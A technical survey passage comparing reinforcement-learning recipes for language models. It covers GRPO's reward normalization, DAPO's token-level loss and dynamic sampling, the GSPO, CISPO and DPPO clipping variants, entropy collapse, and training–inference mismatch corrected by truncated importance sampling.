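- *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the right format. Over five runs, GRPO's outputs had the right format 76% of the time. Without the standard deviation this fell to 0%, while accuracy hardly changed (29.3% against 30.2%). Normalizing each reward separately gave the best results, 81% for format and 32.8% for accuracy.

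ScaleRL, a much larger comparison, found batch-wide normalization only slightly better than GRPO's. The choice therefore seems minor when there is a single right-or-wrong reward and the problems vary in difficulty. It deserves more attention when a recipe combines several rewards or when nearly all rewards are the same.

### Averaging over all tokens

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, kept GRPO's standard deviation but changed the averaging. Instead of averaging within each response first, DAPO takes one average over all tokens in the group:

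$$\frac{\text{sum of } L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t} \text{ over every token in the group}}{|y_1| + \dots + |y_G|}.$$

As in GRPO, $L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for one token. DAPO also replaces the single clipping limit $\varepsilon$ with two, and sets the upper one, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, higher than the lower one, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Yu and colleagues were training a 32-billion-parameter model to write responses of up to 20,480 tokens. They argue that with GRPO's averaging, the model learns too little from good long responses and is penalized too little for long stretches of gibberish and repetition. In their runs, both length and entropy rose unhealthily. With a single average, a good or bad pattern is treated the same in responses of any length.

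The change has a side effect that *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. Subtracting the group mean makes the positive and negative advantages add up to zero, and averaging within each response first preserves this balance. With a single average over all tokens, each side's weight also depends on the length of its responses. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, their total weight is twice as large. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same argument for agents, whose rollouts vary greatly in length.

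This imbalance is correct under the derivation of REINFORCE, where every token of a response gets the full advantage, so a long response should contribute more in total. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor preserves this weighting exactly, and DAPO's token count nearly does when it covers a whole batch. However, a few very long failures can then dominate an update. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that many long, unsuccessful samples in a batch can make a single token average unstable late in training. It therefore averages over all tokens of one rollout, then over rollouts. *What Broke & Why* also recommends averaging within each response first, the opposite of DAPO's advice.

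Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the two rules with everything else fixed. They trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

| Model and training data | Best score: within each response first | Best score: all tokens | Final score: within each response first | Final score: all tokens |
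|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 | 48.8 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 | 35.4 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 | 48.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 |

A single average had a higher best score in three of the four cases but a lower final score in three. Every gap was under three points. Huang, Zeng and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers. It had the highest final score in three cases but the highest best score in only two, so their claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

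Which rule works better may depend on the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging the loss over all tokens at once worked better for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, while averaging within each response first usually worked better for the post-trained version. They suggest that a post-trained model already reasons stably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful.

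### Groups with equal rewards

If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group gives no gradient however the advantages are normalized. (The standard deviation is also zero, so code adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This happens with easy prompts as well as hard ones. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, a group of 16 responses will be all correct 44% of the time. As the model improves, more groups are all correct, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the gradient, and the average gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

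DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group of responses that is all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. If half the groups are discarded, filling a batch of 512 prompts requires sampling about 1,024.

The discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient, so discarding them does not, in principle, change its average direction. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups per step steady, which is much like increasing the batch size as the problems become easier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the extra sampling uses more compute. Yu and colleagues argue that it need not take much more time. When all accelerators wait for the longest responses to finish, additional short ones can run in the meantime, and in their test the model reached the same score sooner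 with dynamic sampling. In a system that never leaves accelerators idle, all of the extra generation would add to the running time.

### Reading DAPO's ablation table

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques to GRPO one after another. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
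| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

Overlong filtering leaves a response out of the loss if it hits the length limit, because its reasoning may have been sound. Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

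The whole package raised the score by 20 points in this setup, and each technique helped at least a little when added to those above it. The table can't show what each technique is worth alone, because the gains depend on the order. Suppose two techniques each raise a score from 30 to 38 alone and together raise it to 40. Whichever comes first seems to be worth 8 points, and the other 2. The token-level loss came after two techniques that also deal with overlong responses, and it might have gained more than 1 point if it had come first. Dynamic sampling might have gained more or less in an earlier position. The table covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques.

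The scores are also noisy. Even with 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, chance in the sampled answers alone gives a score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and differences between training runs add to that. A gain of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence, although Yu and colleagues also report that the token-level loss made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

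The baseline may also have been weak. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with its own recipe. DAPO beat that by 3 points with half as many training steps, which is useful but much less than its 20-point gain over the GRPO baseline.

### Did GRPO win by discarding prompts?

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that GRPO does better than plain REINFORCE mainly because of how it treats prompts whose responses are all wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt and rewards of 1 and −1, and tuned each method separately. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

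| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT++ (correct responses only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Reinforce-Rej runs REINFORCE after dropping prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It matched GRPO without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. RAFT++ came close to GRPO while training only on correct answers. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO overtook it.

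Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with several variants of REINFORCE and compared their rewards during training to find the source of the gain. Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong helped most. Removing only those whose answers were all right helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation after removing both kinds added almost nothing. They infer that GRPO works well because it discards bad samples, and that its normalization hardly matters.

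One of the paper's own variants casts doubt on the inference that GRPO's gain came from discarding all-wrong groups. When the variant only subtracted the group mean, the reward did not improve and the KL divergence rose. Subtracting the mean sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, which removes the group as effectively as a filter, so this variant should have improved too if the inference were right. Because the variant is GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the result could even be read as evidence for that division. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can learn as well without GRPO's normalization as with it once groups with uniform rewards are removed.

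The harm from all-wrong prompts also depends on the reward values. If a wrong answer gets −1 and there is no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four responses. When the model almost always fails, these updates nearly cancel out on average and mostly add noise. If a wrong answer gets 0, all-wrong prompts contribute nothing even to plain REINFORCE, and the all-right prompts add noise instead.

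### When outcomes are random

Unlike the answer to a math problem, the result of a biological experiment is partly a matter of chance, so a useful model should predict its probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO fails at this because it divides by the standard deviation.

Their models output a probability $\hat{p}$ that an outcome will occur. The reward is $\log \hat{p}$ if it does and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ if it does not, so the average reward is highest when $\hat{p}$ is the true probability. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occurred.

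In the first experiment, 10,000 artificial questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own random rate of positive outcomes. The model was a table of probabilities for choosing a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene in human cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The training outcomes came from a large laboratory screen that used the gene-editing technology CRISPR, and the test used genes held out from training.

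| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO drove its predictions to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 for every category below. Removing the standard deviation fixed this overconfidence in both experiments. Accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below one half.

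An example with two predictions shows the cause. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model samples predictions of 0.7 and 0.9. The reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher than the reward for 0.7 if the outcome occurs, and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average it is lower, since $0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 = -0.15$, so an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation will favor 0.7. But dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two turns the advantages into 1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. The prediction of 0.9 then has an advantage of 1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, for an average of +0.4, so GRPO pushes the model toward 0.9 and beyond. Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it.

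All predictions in a group face the same observed outcome, so the standard deviation depends on that outcome. Dividing by it shrinks the rare, heavy penalties for overconfidence. The result therefore differs from the analysis of Davis and Recht, in which the weighting leaves the best answer to each prompt unchanged. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping limit and the number of updates per batch on the artificial data, and neither had much effect on calibration.

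Rewards that depend on the other responses in a group, such as a bonus for variety, are another exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated how a model trained with such a bonus would split its probability between two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted this split by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

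## When is clipping needed, and in which form?

Clipping has no effect when a model takes a single update on fresh data. It matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates, train on old rollouts, or sample with software that computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. Some limit on updates seems necessary in these cases, but PPO's limit on the importance ratio suits language models poorly because it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Since 2025, developers have widened the limit (DAPO), applied it to whole responses (GSPO), capped the ratio without stopping the update (CISPO), and limited the change in probability instead (DPPO).

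### The first update on a batch

At the first gradient step on fresh data, every importance ratio equals one. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that GSPO, GRPO and RLOO have equivalent gradients at that step, apart from the scale of the advantages. Their gradients differ only once the policy has changed.

How often clipping can act therefore depends on the recipe. DeepSeekMath took one update per batch, so clipping could not act. Ahmadian and colleagues took two, and clipping affected less than 5% of their loss. The DAPO recipe samples 8,192 responses at a time and takes 16 updates on them, so clipping can act on all but the first. Evidence that clipping is unnecessary in the first two recipes is only weak evidence that it is unnecessary in DAPO.

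### GRPO without the ratio

This matters for interpreting *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026), which tested RGRA, a version of GRPO without the importance ratio and clipping. RGRA keeps GRPO's normalized group advantage and KL penalty. The paper also tested GRPO with all negative advantages set to zero, and RGRA with raw rewards in place of advantages. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five English mathematics benchmarks.

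| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA (no ratio or clipping) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary, but their list of settings omits the number of updates per batch for both GRPO and RGRA. If there was only one update per batch, the two methods were the same algorithm, and the differences between their results are due to chance. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size, since two problems on AMC23, the smallest benchmark, change the average by one point.

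If there were several updates, the result is informative but applies to a narrow setting. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, could write at most 512 tokens, and trained on 1,800 grade-school problems. They were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, here about a tenth of the model's size. Policies probably drift less under these conditions than in a long reasoning run.

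The experiment is better evidence that the baseline matters. With raw rewards in place of advantages, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points lower and ended up worse than before training. The rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, so without a baseline, training reinforced even wrong answers in the right format. Negative advantages also seemed to matter, especially for the smallest model. Without them, its responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues had almost matched GRPO by training larger models only on correct responses.

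### What goes wrong without a limit

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100% accuracy on them. A policy gradient with importance ratios but no clipping collapsed, even with the very small learning rate usual in this field.

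Training stayed stable when the only restriction was to block a token's update if the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5 since sampling. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition. With a threshold of 0.8, training collapsed again. The instability came mainly from a few updates that kept lowering the probability of tokens the model had considered very likely.

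PPO's ordinary clipping would also block all of these updates, because a token whose probability has fallen by more than 0.5 has a ratio below 0.5. The test is therefore good evidence that some limit is necessary, but it doesn't show that PPO's is the wrong one. The baseline also matters, because the same restriction failed when Qi and colleagues measured the change from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those the sampling software had used.

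### Rare and common tokens

The case against PPO's form of clipping starts from its limit on relative changes in a token's probability. With a limit of 0.2, PPO stops pushing the probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

| Probability at sampling | Stops rising at | Stops falling at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | Never | 0.72 |

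The upper limit for the last token would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit has no effect on any token with a probability above 0.83. A token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002 in one batch. Growing by 20% per batch, it needs at least 22 batches to reach 0.5, even if the model samples it at the right place every time.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch and 0.5 in 16. Consistent with this arithmetic, Yu and colleagues found that tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They kept the lower limit unchanged because they expected loosening it to push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero, leaving the model fewer tokens to sample.

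Clipping equally on both sides also slightly favors decreases. Undoing a 20% fall takes a 25% rise, so a range of 0.8 to 1.2 lets a token's probability fall a little faster than it can recover. DAPO's range of 0.8 to 1.28 slightly favors increases.

### Entropy collapse

Yu and colleagues raised the limit to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In their first GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly, and the responses within some groups became almost identical. With the higher limit, entropy stayed up, although accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by only two points.

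Petrenko and colleagues explain why entropy tends to fall in the first place. Under simplifying assumptions, the change in entropy at one position after a small on-policy update is

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(a)\, A(a)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(a) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\big],$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$ and the bar marks the average log-probability. Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likely one to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, and raising the unlikely one to 0.15 increases it to 0.42. A good pretrained model usually gives more probability to tokens that lead to right answers, so rewarding right answers mostly sharpens the distribution. This happens with fresh data too, but several updates on the same batch amplify it.

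Clipping slows the process. If every token's ratio stays within the limits, then

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \;\le\; H_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}.$$

DAPO's limits allow entropy to fall by at most 20% per batch and to rise by at most 28%. These bounds are approximate, because clipping checks only the tokens that the model sampled and does not pull a ratio back once it is outside the limits.

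Petrenko and colleagues compared the algorithms by training Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. GRPO, which made two passes over each batch, lost almost 90% of its entropy. RLOO, which made a single update per batch, lost considerably less, and DAPO and GSPO also kept more than GRPO. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher accuracy, especially on AppWorld. A model whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO on one task learned the other task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy continued to learn.

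#### Rounding errors

Rounding can undo DAPO's adjustment. Common training software rounds model outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. For a token with probability 0.01, the log-probability can then change only in steps of 1/32, so the ratio changes in steps of about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding raises the ratio on average, so tokens reach the upper limit sooner and the lower limit later, which is the opposite of DAPO's intended effect.

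However, the average shift for this token is below 0.01%, compared with limits of 20% and 28%, so the theorem may not be the main explanation. Still, tokens did hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often with rounding. When the researchers computed the ratios in full precision and also trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose in a setting where it had previously collapsed. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

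#### Controlling entropy directly

A fixed upper limit can also overshoot. In some runs, DAPO's entropy rose out of control. Petrenko and colleagues therefore propose two methods that aim to keep entropy near its initial level:

- ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32. It raises the limit by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and lowers it by 5% when entropy is above.
- REPO changes the advantage to $A - \beta\,(\log \pi_\theta - \overline{\log \pi_\theta})$, which favors unlikely tokens when $\beta$ is positive. A controller doubles the strength of this term when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high.

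ADAPO scored higher than DAPO, and GRPO scored higher with REPO than without it. But plain RLOO with one update per batch and the numerical fixes did best, completing 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest scores on the benchmark at the time. On this evidence, the clipping variants are mostly ways to handle off-policy data, which developers accept because strictly on-policy training requires new rollouts before every update.

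An experiment by Qi and colleagues casts some doubt on DAPO's choice of which limit to loosen. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO's limits, then removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both made learning fast and stable. The upper limit seems to control variety, as Yu and colleagues thought, but the lower limit affects learning speed more.

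### GSPO: one ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, moved clipping from tokens to whole responses. GSPO, developed by Alibaba's Qwen team and used to train its Qwen3 models, gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\Big].$$

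The limits are very narrow, 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above, because averaging over a response makes the ratio move less. The probability of the whole response can still change a lot. A response of 1,000 tokens can become 49% more likely before clipping stops it, and one of 10,000 tokens can become 55 times as likely. Increases in the probabilities of some tokens can also offset decreases in others.

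Zheng and colleagues argue that since the reward is assigned to the whole response, the correction should be applied to the whole response too. They also argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token can't correct for the difference between two distributions and only adds noise. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a single-sample ratio, though noisy, is right on average for the next token, and the noise can average out over the millions of tokens in a batch. GSPO's own ratio isn't exact either. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that taking the root of the full product reduces its variance but introduces bias. Zheng later defended single-token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*.

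GSPO's experimental results are stronger than its theory. In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four updates per batch, GSPO scored higher than a tuned GRPO for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. GRPO also needed a workaround because the model kept routing the same tokens to different experts, while GSPO worked without it.

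Another explanation is that GSPO filters out responses whose probability has drifted, which keeps training closer to on-policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this with an experiment that ran GSPO on the same 30-billion-parameter architecture with and without multiplying by $s_i$, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected with limits as narrow as those of Zheng and colleagues, because $s_i$ is almost exactly one for most responses that aren't clipped.

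The drawback of GSPO is that it keeps or discards each response as a whole. *HISPO* (2026) objects that this ignores differences between the segments of a long chain of reasoning. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search the web, still bases its objective on GSPO.

### CISPO: cap the weight, keep the gradient

In *DAPO*'s runs the tokens that hit the upper limit were rare ones, and some rare tokens matter a great deal, for example those with which a model starts to question its own work. Once PPO clips such a token, it contributes nothing to the remaining updates on that batch. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open-weight reasoning model, caps the importance ratio instead of dropping the token. In its simplest form, each token contributes

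$$\min(\rho_t,\, c)\;\hat{A}_t\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the cap and the algorithm treats the capped ratio as a constant. No token ever loses its gradient. MiniMax presented CISPO as a faster algorithm than those that clip token updates.

The drawback of CISPO is that it keeps pushing up a token whose probability has already risen far, only with a limited weight. In the stability test of Qi and colleagues, CISPO collapsed earlier than the version with no cap. They suspect that the cap systematically weakens the gradient of rare tokens, whose ratios are the most volatile. CISPO also collapsed in one of their larger runs, with a 30-billion-parameter model. But MiniMax trained a large model with it, and ScaleRL uses it in preference to DAPO's loss. These results need not conflict, because the size of the cap, the age of the data and the numerical precision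 can all affect stability.

### DPPO: limit the change in probability

Qi and colleagues go back to the reason for clipping. TRPO limited how far the policy's whole distribution could move. One measure of that distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has shifted from some tokens to others. It equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho_t - 1|\,\big].$$

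PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the token that the model sampled, which is a very noisy estimate of this average. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, although the probability has changed by only about 0.01. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, it has changed by 0.19, but the ratio of 0.81 is still within PPO's limit.

DPPO, short for divergence proximal policy optimization, keeps the importance ratio as a weight but bases the decision to stop on the change in probability. It maximizes the sum of $M_t\,\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t$ over tokens, where

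$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \ \text{ and }\ |\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)| > \delta, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first condition limits the rule to updates that would move the token's probability further from its starting value. Replacing the second condition with $|\rho_t - 1| > \varepsilon$ recovers PPO's clipping. The rule needs only the sampled token's two probabilities, so it adds almost no overhead. A more exact version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

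### The same two tokens under each rule

Suppose a right answer of 1,000 tokens contains a rare token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 since sampling. A wrong answer of the same length contains a common token whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. The probabilities of all other tokens are unchanged. The table shows the weight on each token's gradient at the next update, before multiplying by the advantage, with a cap of 5 for CISPO and a threshold of 0.1 for DPPO.

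| Algorithm | Rare token, rising | Common token, falling |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no ratio | 1 | 1 |
| PPO or GRPO (0.2) | 0 | 0.81 |
| DAPO (0.2 and 0.28) | 0 | 0.81 |
| GSPO | 0, for the whole response | 1.00 |
| CISPO | 2 | 0.81 |
| DPPO | 2 | 0 |

DAPO's higher limit makes no difference here, since the rare token's probability is already above 0.0128. GSPO reacts the most strongly. Doubling one token's probability moves the average ratio of a 1,000-token response to 1.0007, above the limit of 1.0004, so the other 999 tokens lose their gradient as well. In a 2,000-token response, the same change would have stayed within the limit. CISPO and DPPO both let the rare token's probability keep rising, DPPO up to 0.11 and CISPO without a limit. DPPO is the only one of the six methods that protects the common token.

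Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using DAPO's higher clipping limit in five settings, all with Qwen3 models of 8 or 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and more stably than either, while both alternatives became unstable or collapsed in some runs. DPPO also beat GRPO on chat data when both were trained with learned reward models, so its advantage extends beyond right-or-wrong rewards. DPPO's developers ran these comparisons themselves, but they cover more settings than the original evidence for GSPO.

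Later work has accepted the diagnosis more readily than the exact remedy. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes PPO's clipping as a noisy stand-in for total variation, and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) agrees that ratio limits are too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for using the same threshold at every position. The theory of Qi and colleagues gives some support to that criticism. The error from weighting each token by its own ratio is an average, over sampled responses, of

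$$R(y)\sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big).$$

No tokens follow the last one, so its product is empty and equals one, and a change there adds no error. A change at the first token combines with the drift of every later token. This suggests limiting changes more strictly early in a response than late.

The same theory can't determine how strict the limits should be. For a 1,000-token response, the guarantee subtracts a penalty that exceeds the largest possible reward once total variation at any position can reach 0.0007. Yet the restriction that stabilized training in the test above allowed a single token's probability to fall by 0.5, so useful thresholds come from experiments.

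## How much instability came from software rather than the algorithm?

Some training runs that collapse with standard software stay stable, with the same algorithm and data, when the program that generates text and the program that computes gradients assign exactly the same token probabilities. Normally these probabilities differ slightly even with identical weights, so nominally on-policy training is really off-policy. This training–inference mismatch causes part of the instability that researchers had tried to fix with new loss functions. It can't explain all of it, because old rollouts also cause instability, and the mismatch tends to grow once training is already going wrong.

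### Same weights, different probabilities

Developers generate rollouts with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which produces text quickly, one token at a time. They compute gradients with a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron, which processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. The two use different kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator, which add up the same numbers in different orders.

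The order of additions matters because computers round the results. In bfloat16 (BF16), the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 1/128. Adding 1/256 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds to 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1 + 1/128. Real kernels usually keep running sums in a more precise format, so a single sum rarely has an error this large, but the rounding recurs in every layer.

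An inference engine can even give different answers to the same request when it should give identical ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered one request 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because the batch size, the number of requests the engine handles together, changed with how busy the server was, and kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches. With kernels that always split sums in the same way, all 1,000 answers were identical.

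Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined such differences in reinforcement learning by loading the same weights into vLLM and FSDP and comparing the probabilities of the same tokens. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

### Small errors over a long response

Suppose the training software gives half the tokens in a response a probability 2% higher than the inference engine did, and the other half a probability 2% lower. The errors average to zero, but token probabilities multiply, so each pair of opposite errors contributes a factor of 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. The product is 0.98 over 100 tokens but 0.135 over 10,000, which makes the longer response 7.4 times less likely under the training software than under the engine that generated it.

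The same arithmetic works with measured errors. The average loss of log-probability per token is the KL divergence between the two programs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated it on solutions to mathematics problems as 0.00064 for an ordinary (dense) 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.00154 for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Multiplying it by the number of tokens in a response gives the average gap for the whole response. The table converts this gap into how many times less likely a response typically is under the training software.

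| Response length | Errors of ±2% | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 tokens | 7.4 | 600 | 4.6 million |

The problem hardly affected the short responses of early RLHF, which may be why it drew little attention before models wrote long chains of reasoning. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on the resulting gradient error that grows with the square of the response length.

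### Truncated importance sampling

PPO and GRPO already contain an importance ratio, but in a common implementation it misses this error. Before the first update, the training software recomputes the probabilities of all sampled tokens and uses them as $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Every ratio then starts at exactly one, whatever probabilities the inference engine used. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ stands for the engine's probabilities, the complete ratio is

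$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO's ratio leaves out $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, which reflects the disagreement between the two programs. Yao and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by the missing factor, up to a cap $C$:

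$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},\ C\right).$$

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the inference engine, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.3 in the engine and 0.15 in the training software counts half. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the engine and 0.05 in the training software counts double instead of five times. The cap keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the gradient, but it introduces some bias.

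Within three weeks, five open-source training frameworks had adopted TIS. It also made it practical to generate rollouts with less compute. Liu, Yao and colleagues used it in FlashRL, which generates rollouts with a quantized model, whose numbers are rounded to fewer bits.

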